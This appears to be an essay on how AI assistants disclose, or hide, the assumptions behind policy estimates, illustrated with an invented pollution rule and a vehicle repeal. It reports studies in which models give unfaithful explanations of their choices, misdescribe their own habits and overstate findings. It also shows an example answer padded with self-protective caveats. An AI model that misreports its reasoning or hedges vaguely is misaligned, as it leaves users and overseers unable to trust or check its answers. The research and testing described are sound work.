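Instead of asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, an assistant can list the possible readings and answer each one, which saves the user a round of questions. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) describes models trained to do this.

The broadest evidence on recent assistants is more mixed. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions when information was missing, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them out. Someone who doesn't have a car might book a hotel based on a travel plan that assumes, without saying so, that they do. On average across 14 of the models, the assistant went ahead with a clearly stated assumption in about 36 percent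 of the cases where information was missing. The other 64 percent include cases where the assistant asked first, so they weren't all silent guesses.

Telling an assistant to behave differently may not help much. Song and colleagues told two of Google's Gemma models to adopt their least common behaviour on each of 23 traits. In the larger model, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 17 to 98 percent, but its rarest way of handling missing information rose only from 2 to 12 percent. In the smaller model, the rarest way of handling missing information became no more common. Larger GPT and Claude models may well be easier to steer, but an agency that adds "state your assumptions" to its standard prompt should check that the instruction works.

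These studies all concern details that the user left out, but a complete question can still contain a hidden value judgment. Even if a user asks for the net benefit of the vehicle repeal through 2055 at a 3 percent discount rate, the answer depends on how many years of fuel costs to count, which few users would think to mention. An assistant that is good at spotting gaps in a request could easily miss this choice.

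### Lost qualifications and confident wording

Sometimes the source states its limits and the assistant drops them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category of people or things instead of the group studied
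- put a past result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One abstract described its findings as having "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2's summary turned this remark about relevance into advice by stating that these officials should consider more formal designs.

About 20 percent of the medical abstracts had broad conclusions. The table shows how many percentage points higher the figure was for the summaries.

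| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +36 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, helped, but people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change that setting.

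The models also did worse than experts who had summarized medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Experts are a high standard, though, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

The measure is also strict, since it counts "coffee does not increase" as broader than "coffee did not increase". The researchers didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret broad claims, still warns that chatbots may summarise findings in ways the scientists would consider misleading.

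The same habit would seriously distort a policy estimate. If a summary of EPA's analysis says that repeal gains $790 billion but drops the conditions behind that figure, the reader won't learn that the gain depends on them.

Readers can't reliably tell from an assistant's tone whether an answer is wrong. Sadi and colleagues found that 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64 percent compared with 40 percent of unhedged answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were.

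More hedging in policy analysis wouldn't reveal its assumptions. "Repeal may save about $790 billion" is hedged, but the reader still doesn't know that the figure depends on a choice about fuel.

### Asking the assistant why

A user who suspects a hidden choice can ask about it afterwards, but can check only some of the answers. If the assistant replies that it used a 7 percent discount rate, anyone can redo the calculation and see whether the numbers match. But if the user asks why it chose 7 percent, there is usually nothing to check the answer against. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that analysis done by prompting an assistant leaves no auditable record by default.

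*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that healthy people give plausible reasons for their choices that don't reflect how they actually chose. Language models may do something similar. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the internal processes that produce their answers, and that their explanations may simply agree with the user.

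*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 faced a moral dilemma about a vehicle and pedestrians. The model chose to continue straight and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason for its first choice. The paper also reports a similarly misleading explanation from Claude Opus 4.5.

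An assistant's frank confession isn't much better evidence than a confident defence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess writers' ages, told them the true ages, and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 explanations. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the one most influenced by it. The same caution applies to Claude's apology in the Cato Institute exchange.

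Asking a model about its general habits doesn't work well either. Song and colleagues asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about what they usually do. In every response, the models answered that they qualify their conclusions, but they did so in 31 percent of cases. In 62 percent of responses, they answered that they flag their assumptions and proceed, but they did this in 36 percent of cases. Across all 23 traits, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour about half the time, and random answers would have matched a third of the time. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) finds that a change of wording can shift what models report about their own state when the state itself hasn't changed.

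Explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that when other models tried to predict how a model would answer related questions, reading its explanations corrected about a third of their mistakes in the best cases. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are much better than smaller ones at naming changes to a text that would change their own answer.

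It makes sense to treat an assistant's explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose an assistant says it used a 7 percent discount rate because official American guidance requires it. The user can open a new conversation and ask for the same calculation for a British rule, for which the official rate is 3.5 percent. If the assistant uses 7 percent again without comment, its explanation was probably wrong.

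### A test anyone can run

Disclosure policies often achieve little. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* cites a study of 5.2 million papers in which 70 percent of journals had a policy on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1 percent of papers published after 2023 disclosed any. Someone therefore has to check the assistant's answers. A simple way is to ask it about a policy whose contested assumptions the tester already knows.

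The tester first lists the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion in at least one defensible version of the analysis. Opposing analyses are the best place to find them, because each side tends to point out what the other left out. The estimates by EPA and Resources for the Future, for example, yield eight such assumptions on whether the vehicle repeal leaves Americans better off.

Suppose an assistant answers that repeal brings a net gain of $790 billion, after subtracting drivers' extra fuel costs, at a 3 percent discount rate and ordinary oil prices. It adds that this figure counts two and a half years of fuel costs, a choice economists disagree about, and that counting lifetime costs gives a loss of $180 billion. It also mentions that the estimate puts no price on greenhouse gases, an omission critics dispute. The table scores this invented answer, with net effects in billions of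 dollars.

| Assumption | Effect of two choices | Stated | Marked as disputed | Alternative given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel costs counted | 2.5 years +790, lifetime −180 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discount rate | 7% +89, 3% −180 | Yes | No | No |
| Oil prices | Low +250, ordinary −180 | Yes | No | No |
| What the total includes | Savings only +1,300, costs as well −180 | Yes | No | No |
| Price on greenhouse gases | None +690, worldwide damage −710 | Yes | Yes | No |
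| Where climate damage counts | United States +490, worldwide −710 | No | No | No |
| Manufacturers' extra profits | Counted +690, left out −170 | No | No | No |
| Health harm from dirtier air | Unpriced +250, priced probably a loss | No | No | No |

The last row assumes that vehicles cause at least a third of the $780 billion in air-quality harm that Resources for the Future estimated for vehicles and power plants together.

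Each score is the share of listed assumptions that get a "yes." The answer states five of the eight assumptions (63 percent), marks two as disputed (25 percent) and gives an alternative result for one (13 percent). An assistant that reported only the first score would seem fairly open about its assumptions, even though its user would learn about only two disagreements.

The tester should count an assumption as stated only if the reader can tell which choice the assistant made, so "Results depend on assumptions" doesn't count. "This figure is uncertain" doesn't count as showing that a choice is disputed, because people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whose climate damage counts. If the assistant asks a question first, the tester should record that, tell the assistant to use its own judgment, and score the next answer.

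The tester then words the question in three ways. A neutral version might ask whether the repeal leaves Americans better or worse off. A left-leaning version might ask how much harm comes from scrapping vehicle pollution limits, and a right-leaning version might ask how much families save now that the EV mandate is gone. None should mention assumptions, because the test is whether the assistant states them unprompted. The tester runs each version five times, for 15 answers in total, and starts a new conversation each time with memory and personal settings turned off. Ideally, two people score the answers separately.

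The average measures how much the assistant discloses, and comparing the versions shows whether disclosure depends on the user's apparent politics. For example, an assistant might mention the missing climate damage only to users who already oppose the repeal and so need the warning least. But with five runs per version, a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance.

### What the test misses

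The scores depend on how complete the tester's list of assumptions is. If EPA and its critics share an assumption that neither defends, the tester will probably leave it out, and an assistant that also leaves it out loses no marks. The method also counts every assumption equally, although the fuel choice changes the result by $970 billion and the discount rate by $269 billion. A tester could weight the marks by these amounts, but the amounts depend on the other choices in the analysis.

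An assistant can also score well without being useful, by adding the same long set of caveats to every answer or by calling everything disputed. The second is a real possibility, since the models in Su and Cardie's study called many clear questions ambiguous. Adding two or three settled points to the list helps to catch this. For example, an assistant should lose marks if it treats the fact that burning gasoline releases carbon dioxide as disputed.

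The test doesn't check whether a statement is true. An assistant may state that it used a 3 percent discount rate and then copy a figure calculated at 7 percent, so the tester should recalculate at least one result. The test also doesn't show what an agent tried and abandoned before it wrote the answer, and the tester needs a full log to see that. The result applies only to the question and model version tested. An assistant that does well on the vehicle repeal, which newspapers and think tanks have argued over all year, may do much worse on a state insurance bill that nobody has written about.

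## Writing an answer that shows its assumptions

An answer can show its assumptions and still be short if the writer, whether an assistant or a staffer editing an assistant's draft, discloses only those that could reverse the conclusion. After finding them, the writer can work out what kind of disagreement each involves and how to handle it. The answer should state each assumption next to the number it affects and name whoever made it.

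### Finding the assumptions that matter

The invented rule from earlier costs $1.5 billion now and yields benefits of $100 million a year for 30 years. Suppose it limits an air pollutant and its benefits are avoided deaths, mostly among older people. Suppose also that 40 percent of those benefits go to people across a border. The agency behind the rule reports a net gain of $460 million at a 3 percent discount rate. A user asks an assistant, "What would this rule cost the economy?"

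The writer lists the assumptions behind the $460 million figure, replaces them one at a time with alternatives that some informed people would defend, and recalculates. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| The agency's assumption | Alternative | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 3% | 7% | −260 |
| Everyone's benefits count | Only US residents' benefits count | −320 |
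| Every death avoided counts equally | Years of life saved count instead | −520 |
| Compliance costs $1.5 billion | 20% more | +160 |
| Benefits last 30 years | 25 years | +240 |
| Benefits begin in the first year | They begin two years later | +350 |

The first three alternatives turn the gain into a loss, so they belong in the answer. The other three only change its size, so a short answer can leave them out. Someone who needs to know how large the gain is would also want to see the ones that change it a lot, because a 20 percent cost overrun cuts it by nearly two-thirds.

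Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of combinations. If compliance costs 20 percent more and the benefits also stop after 25 years, the rule's costs exceed its benefits by about $60 million, although its benefits would still exceed its costs if only one of these happened. A short answer can leave out the combination if the two changes are unrelated. But if one cause could produce both, such as equipment that is expensive to install and wears out early, the writer should mention the combination.

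### Switching values

A switching value is the value of an assumption at which the conclusion changes. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, uses the term. Circular A-4's method for effects without a price works the same way.

To find the switching value for the discount rate, the writer looks for the rate at which the rule's benefits equal its cost, in millions of dollars:

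100 × (1 − (1+r)^−30)/r = 1,500

The fraction must therefore equal 15. No simple formula gives r, but it is easy to find by trial and error. The fraction is 15.4 at 5 percent, 14.5 at 5.5 percent and 15.0 at 5.2 percent, so the rule passes at any discount rate below about 5.2 percent.

The same approach works for the share of the benefits that the analyst counts. At 3 percent, the full benefits are worth 100 × 19.6, or $1,960 million. A share s breaks even when

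s × 1,960 = 1,500

which gives s = 0.765. In whole percentages, the rule passes if the analyst counts at least 77 percent of the benefits. The required share depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value of $100 million a year (millions) | Share of benefits needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,240 | 67% |
| 3% | $1,960 | 77% |
| 3.5% (British rate) | $1,839 | 82% |
| 5% | $1,537 | 98% |
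| 7% | $1,241 | 121% |

At 7 percent, the rule fails unless the benefits are 21 percent larger than the agency thinks.

A switching value can also narrow an all-or-nothing argument. Cordes suggested that Americans might value a dollar of benefit abroad at less than a dollar. If they value it at w dollars, the analyst counts 0.6 + 0.4w of the total, which reaches 0.765 when w is 0.41. At a 3 percent discount rate, readers can therefore accept the rule if they would count a foreign dollar at 50 cents, but not at 30 cents, without having to defend an exact figure.

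A switching value of 5.2 percent for the discount rate doesn't show whether that rate is reasonable, so readers still need to know which rates people use and why. The switching value also depends on the other assumptions. If the analyst leaves out foreign benefits, it falls to about 1.2 percent.

### Ethical, empirical and verbal choices

The writer then sorts the disagreements into ethical, empirical and verbal ones. For the invented rule, the compliance cost is an empirical question and the weight given to people abroad is an ethical one. A verbal disagreement often disappears once the writer replaces the disputed word with a description of what it refers to.

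The user's question is ambiguous because the cost to "the economy" could mean the $1.5 billion that businesses pay to comply, the net effect after subtracting benefits, or the effect on GDP (the value of everything the country produces). These can differ a great deal, because preventing a retired person's death adds little to GDP even though people value it highly. The writer can give the compliance cost first, then the net figure, and label both.

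Some choices, such as the British discount rate, are partly empirical and partly ethical. Two people might both want a rate of 2 percent, one because they expect slow growth and the other because they care more about later generations. A better forecast could change the first person's mind but probably not the second's, so it helps to separate the empirical part from the ethical part.

An answer can hide a value judgment by presenting it as a fact. For example, "Research supports a 3 percent discount rate" makes a partly ethical choice sound like a finding. An answer can also make the opposite mistake. If it says that people have different values about whether a pollutant is dangerous, it treats a factual claim as if it didn't need to be checked.

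### Asking, following a convention or showing several results

Asking the user makes sense when the user probably knows the answer and the result depends on it. An agency economist knows which guidance applies, but most people couldn't say which discount rate they want. A user who already has a conclusion in mind may also choose the rate that supports it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, tells assistants to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, for example, the assistant should answer for the city in New York and mention that the user may have meant another one.

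Using a named convention makes the result comparable with other analyses and stops the writer from choosing a rate to suit the conclusion. But conventions contain value judgments too. The invented rule shows a net loss under the 2003 version of Circular A-4 but could have shown a gain of $740 million under the 2023 version. "Standard federal practice" could mean either version, so an answer has to name the one it uses.

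Showing several results lets readers apply their own values, but three choices with two options each produce eight results, which is too many for a short answer. The writer can instead change one choice at a time or give a switching value.

For most users, the best default for an ethical choice is to show the alternatives, because the writer has no special authority to make that choice. For empirical choices, the writer can use the best-supported estimate and give a range if it matters. The writer can follow a convention when comparability matters more than the particular option, as in choosing which year's dollars to use.

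### Who made the choice, and where to say so

"Benefits were discounted at 3 percent" leaves out who chose the rate. The agency, the user or the assistant may have chosen it, or White House guidance may have required it. The appropriate response depends on the source. A reader can look up the guidance, question the agency or tell the assistant to use another rate.

If the assistant chose an assumption itself, the answer should say so and point to something the reader can check. "I used a 3 percent discount rate, one of the two in the 2003 Circular A-4" is better than an explanation of how the assistant weighed the options, because models' explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable.

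The choice should also appear in the same sentence as the number, or in the label of its row or column. People copy numbers without the text around them, as they did with the $1.3 trillion in savings from the vehicle repeal. If someone pastes "a gain of $460 million at a 3 percent discount rate" into an email, the discount rate will probably go with it, but a disclaimer four paragraphs later won't.

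### Three answers to one question

The following answer to the user's question hides its choices:

> The rule would benefit the economy. Businesses would pay about $1.5 billion to comply, but the rule would prevent eight deaths a year and produce benefits worth $1.96 billion. With a net gain of $460 million, it more than pays for itself.

Every figure matches the agency's analysis. An assistant could have used the same data, counted only US residents, and written with equal confidence that the rule would cost the country $320 million. The first sentence also implies that the gain would show up as economic growth, although the gain consists entirely of deaths avoided.

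This answer shows its choices in fewer than 150 words:

> The agency estimates that complying would cost businesses about $1.5 billion up front and values the benefits at $1.96 billion, for a net gain of about $460 million. Changing any one of three disputed choices the agency made turns that gain into a loss. First, it discounted future benefits at 3 percent a year. At 7 percent, which federal guidance also requires, the rule loses $260 million. Second, it counted people abroad, who receive 40 percent of the benefits. Counting only US residents, the focus of federal guidance, gives a loss of $320 million. Third, it valued every death avoided equally. Counting years of life saved instead, which gives less weight to older people, produces a loss of about $520 million. At a 3 percent discount rate, the rule breaks even if you count about 77 percent of the benefits.

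A supporter and an opponent of the rule could both use this answer, and each could see what the other would have to believe. It leaves out how long the benefits last and the possible delay, because no plausible change to either one alone would change the conclusion.

An assistant that tries to be careful can easily produce something worse:

> The rule may produce a net gain of roughly $460 million, though all economic estimates are uncertain. The result depends on the discount rate, valuing lives in dollars is controversial, and economists may disagree about the methods. Compliance costs may be higher or lower than expected, and businesses may pass costs on to their customers. Some benefits may fall outside the country, and effects may differ between regions. The rule may also have unintended consequences, and new technology or future inflation could change the figures. It would be best to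 consult a qualified expert before relying on this estimate.

All twelve caveats are reasonable. The second, fourth and fifth concern the three choices that matter, but the reader has no way to pick them out. None of them gives the choice the agency made, the alternative or the effect on the result. This answer would score zero on the test described in the previous section. The list would also fit almost any other rule, which suggests that it mainly serves to protect the writer.

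Developers have noticed that people dislike such lists. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to one of its ChatGPT models that reduced unnecessary caveats. Dropping the remark about unintended consequences is an improvement, but a model that learns in training to avoid qualifications in general could also stop stating the discount rate.

### Assumption logs and sensitivity auditing

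Government analysts have had to document their assumptions for years. The main British guidance is *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, the civil service's network of analysts. After a rail franchise competition collapsed over faulty calculations, the government reviewed its models, and the first edition appeared in 2015.

The book recommends an assumptions log, a register of every assumption in an analysis. Each entry should describe the assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who approved it. For the invented rule, an entry might read: "The discount rate is 3 percent. At 7 percent, the $460 million gain becomes a $260 million loss. The agency's economist chose the rate in March under the 2003 Circular A-4, and the chief economist approved it." A separate log covers decisions, such as which method to use.

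Much of this transfers easily to assistants. An assistant can draft the log as it works, and recording who made each assumption exposes any default that nobody chose on purpose. But it shouldn't approve its own entries. The Government Analysis Function requires that someone other than the analyst formally check an analysis, so asking an assistant to review its own assumptions in the same conversation isn't an independent check. The book also suggests a "sunset date" after which nobody should use an analysis without reviewing it. Such a date could have prompted an assistant to recheck the 2 percent discount rate, which the White House withdrew in January 2025, before continuing to use it.

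Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for British government analysts, recommends keeping assumptions, decisions and limitations in one place so that everyone on a project can find them. A single log suits colleagues who have to check or update the work. But a minister reading one number won't open the log, so any entry that could reverse the conclusion also needs to appear beside that number.

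Sensitivity auditing is more suspicious of the analyst. Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how much the output moves. The statistician Andrea Saltelli and the philosopher of science Silvio Funtowicz wanted to examine the whole process, including who built the model and what purpose it serves. In *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they argue for strict transparency whenever a model informs policy and warn that closed models will erode trust in science. Their checklist has seven rules:

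1. Check whether the mathematics is there to impress rather than inform.
2. Hunt for assumptions.
3. Look for uncertain inputs that the analyst has presented as precise.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Be transparent.
6. Do the right sums, which means answering the right question as well as calculating correctly.
7. Explore the assumptions together instead of one at a time.

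Under the first rule, an auditor could object to a reported gain of "$460.04 million" for the invented regulation, since nobody knows the compliance cost to the nearest ten thousand dollars. Under the sixth, the auditor might ask why the analysis calculates a national total when the public argument is about which towns would lose jobs.

"How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis" (2010), by Saltelli and Paola Annoni, gives a geometric argument for the seventh rule. Suppose an analysis has ten assumptions and each can vary from −1 to +1, with the main estimate at zero. The combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. An analyst who changes one assumption at a time stays within a ball of radius 1 around the main estimate, which takes up only about 0.25 percent of the cube's volume. Most of the remaining combinations may be implausible, but the analyst hasn't checked them. Agents have made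 it easy to check them with a multiverse analysis.

The two approaches treat official approval differently. In the British system, the person who commissions an analysis agrees its scope, and a senior official can approve an assumption. A sensitivity auditor would examine that scope as another assumption. This matters when the commissioner wants a particular answer. A department could log and approve an assumption like the low oil prices in the vehicle repeal, and an outsider might still object to it. The log helps the outsider find the assumption, but somebody still has to challenge it.

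### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions that cover how their models should handle contested questions. The models' actual behavior can differ from these instructions.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells assistants that, in most cases, they should give context on moral questions without taking a stance. When a topic has several perspectives, they should present the best arguments for each and divide attention according to both acceptance and evidence. Those two standards can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence behind it. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates list no change to these passages, though the August update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises.

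The clearest basis for disclosure is OpenAI's honesty rules, under which deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a lie of omission. Leaving out a discount rate that turns a gain into a loss seems to qualify. But an assistant that copies a default from its source may not have recognized that there was a choice, so the omission may not be deliberate.

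OpenAI's example of a good answer to whether taxes on the wealthy should rise gives arguments about revenue, fairness, investment and capital flight, then concludes that the decision involves balancing several goals. The example is fair to both sides but contains no estimate, so it offers little guidance on how to answer a user who asks how much a tax would raise when the number depends on a contested assumption.

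Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for similar balance and prefers neutral terms to politically loaded ones. It also forbids creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis, a description that fits the first model answer well. It treats deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as dishonest too, and the list of twelve caveats comes close to being such an answer.

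Anthropic makes an exception for accurate answers within a framework whose assumptions are clear from context. Claude can explain what a tarot card means, for example, without discussing whether tarot works. An economist who asks for a net present value knows that it depends on a discount rate, so the exception could reasonably cover an answer that skips the debate over which rate to use. A staffer who has never heard of discounting wouldn't know this, so the same answer could mislead them.

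OpenAI and Anthropic let businesses that build products on their models change some of these defaults. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant instructed to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A trade association could presumably offer a policy assistant that always leaves out benefits abroad. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of deception, and Anthropic doesn't allow businesses to use Claude to deceive users in harmful ways. Readers of such an assistant's analysis still need to know who set its defaults.

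The developers' documents also conflict with the government guidance, though less than they appear to. The Government Analysis Function wants analysts to quantify the effect of each assumption, while OpenAI tells assistants not to put numbers on their uncertainty by default. But "a gain at 3 percent and a loss at 7" shows the effect of a choice, not the assistant's confidence, and OpenAI does allow ranges for uncertain quantities. Still, a model that has learned to write "about $460 million" instead of giving percentages may apply the habit too widely.

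Another conflict arises when the evidence contradicts an assumption that a department has approved. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree, so Claude should point this out. A civil servant following the approved log would normally use the assumption. An assistant can do both by calculating the official result, attributing the assumption to the department and stating what the evidence suggests instead.

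### When the evidence is one-sided

Showing alternatives can make a settled question look open. In "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that 53 percent of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, although scientists were nowhere near evenly divided.

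An assistant could make the same mistake with the invented rule. Suppose a trade association claims that the pollutant is harmless and that the rule therefore has no benefits and loses the full $1.5 billion. If dozens of independent studies link the pollutant to early deaths, the answer shouldn't list zero next to $100 million a year as though both were reasonable choices. If the user is likely to hear the association's claim, the assistant can report it and explain that the evidence contradicts it.

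The procedure avoids some false balance because it considers only alternatives that informed people would defend, but the writer still has to decide who counts as informed. The developers' documents don't resolve this. OpenAI tells assistants to avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing perspective, and Anthropic asks for several perspectives when empirical or moral consensus is missing, but the model has to judge whether those conditions apply. One sign that a factual question is settled is that people accept the answer even when it hurts their case. If the industry's own scientists agree that the pollutant kills people, the assistant can treat that as established.

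Strong evidence about the facts does not settle the ethical choices. An assistant that says "the science is clear" and then reports a gain of $460 million hides a choice about whose deaths to count behind its confidence about how many people the pollutant kills.

### Choosing the range

A writer can also steer readers by choosing which alternatives to show. The three disputed choices in the model answer, each with two options, produce eight combinations, and the invented rule loses money in seven of them. An opponent could report that seven of eight defensible analyses show a loss.

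A supporter could build a different set, using discount rates of 2 and 3 percent, compliance costs of $1.5 billion and $1.0 billion, and benefits for everyone or for US residents only. The rule then shows a net gain in six of the eight combinations. Every option in both sets has serious defenders. The results differ because all the opponent's alternatives make the rule look worse, while most of the supporter's make it look better.

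Writers can limit this by taking the ends of a range from someone else, such as the rates in official guidance or the figures each side uses. They should look for alternatives in both directions and avoid counting how many combinations pass, since the count depends on which ones they included. A switching value helps because two opponents who agree on everything else will both calculate 5.2 percent. But choosing which switching value to report can still favour a side. A supporter might say that the rule passes at any discount rate below 5.2 percent and leave out that this requires counting everyone abroad.

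### The user who wants one number

Some users have good reasons to want a single figure. A spreadsheet cell holds one value, a budget rule that compares a bill's cost with a fixed limit needs one estimate, and a reporter may have room for only one sentence.

The assistant should then give one number that suits the purpose. An official preparing a document under the current Circular A-4 needs figures that follow it, while a reporter describing the agency's position needs the agency's $460 million. If the purpose isn't clear, the agency's figure is a reasonable choice as long as the answer attributes it to the agency. The same sentence can also include the most important alternative, as in "The agency estimates a net gain of $460 million, which becomes a loss of $320 million if only US residents count."

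Choosing that alternative is also a judgment. Of the three changes, switching to a 7 percent discount rate makes the smallest difference in dollars and switching to years of life makes the largest, but the best one to mention is usually the one people are arguing about. If the user doesn't want even that clause, the assistant can still state the choices in the column heading, as in "Net benefit, agency estimate, 3 percent, including benefits abroad", and leave the cell for the number.

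## How readers respond to disclosed assumptions

An assistant states its assumptions so that readers can judge the policy by their own values. After reading about the invented pollution rule, someone who counts benefits abroad and someone who counts only benefits to US residents should reach different conclusions, and each should know why. Most of the relevant experiments instead measure whether readers still trust the number or the person who supplied it. Trust is a poor measure of whether disclosure worked, because a reader who learns that a $460 million gain depends on a 3 percent discount rate has good reason to trust the figure less.

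### Ranges and vague caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, participants read that the United Kingdom had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

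Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. Roughly 71 percent of readers who saw no caveat trusted the number more than the typical reader of the verbal caveat did. For the range, the figure was roughly 56 percent. The verbal caveat also slightly reduced trust in the people behind the number, but the range had no significant effect on trust in them. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the number less to begin with but reacted to the uncertainty much as others did.

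Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger test, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of those in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. In a second study of 2,309 people in Britain, a range had no measurable effect on trust.

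This favours giving the result at each discount rate over warning that "all economic estimates are uncertain". But readers may not take in much of what a range tells them, and a range that keeps their trust only for that reason is of little use. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, readers found the number about equally uncertain. The range in the BBC article implied that a reported rise in unemployment from 3.8 to 3.9 percent might have been a fall, yet trust in the figure did not drop significantly. In a study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 considered it no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone.

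These ranges also all describe uncertainty about a fact. Readers might respond quite differently to a gain that becomes a loss under someone else's values.

### When scientists state their values

In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed Americans a slide from a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about whether BPA, a chemical in plastics, harms people. On some slides, Spence also said that economic growth, or public health, should be a top national priority. Among 494 people, stating a preference for growth lowered trust by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, and stating one for public health lowered it by 0.46. In a second experiment with 482 people, Spence recommended either more or less regulation, and only the preference for growth had a significant effect on trust, lowering it by 1.05 points.

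Stating values did not significantly raise trust in any subgroup, even among people who shared them. The largest drop in trust, 1.96 points, came from people who put public health first and saw Spence, who favored economic growth, recommend less regulation. They presumably suspected that Spence's values had produced the recommendation. Disclosure is partly meant to help readers notice that possibility, so the drop isn't necessarily a failure.

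Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 people and found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced trust. Ratings of Spence's trustworthiness were 0.12 points lower with a disclosure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The value Spence disclosed mattered more, with ratings about 0.6 points higher for a preference for public health than for one for growth. Spence's conclusion mattered most, with ratings one point higher when Spence found that BPA was harmful.

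Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed people to hearing scientists talk about protecting health. Their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, which could also have affected the result. Their statistical method doesn't explain the disagreement, because they still found a penalty when they applied it to the 2017 data.

Other experiments suggest that disclosure raises trust when readers like what is disclosed. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (Yang, Arpan and colleagues, 2025), people read a medical scientist's reasons for developing AI for diagnosis. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Sharing stories about personal values builds trust and interest in science*, the scientist seemed more trustworthy when those reasons stressed a wish to help others, but not when they stressed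 personal achievement. Koetke (2024) found a similar benefit from describing a scientist as intellectually humble. An unusually partisan disclosure, *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden, had no such benefit. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that learning of it slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally and did not significantly raise Biden supporters' trust.

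Dr. Spence states a general priority but doesn't explain how it affected the conclusion. A sentence such as "At 7 percent, the rule loses $260 million" shows readers how a choice changed the result and lets them reverse it. The penalty that Elliott and colleagues found may therefore not apply to this kind of disclosure.

### Stephen John's case against openness

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic obligation to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. His main case is climate science. Most people can't check the research, so they judge it by their beliefs about how good scientists work. Many wrongly think that good scientists keep values out of their work entirely. If scientists reveal the value judgments that research involves, people who believe this will conclude that something has gone wrong and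 reject well-supported findings. The public then loses trust that the scientists deserved, even though the research is as reliable as before.

The 2009 theft of emails from climate scientists illustrates the problem. Several inquiries found no fabricated data, but a remark about a "trick" for presenting temperatures sounded like fraud to people who expected scientific work to be tidier.

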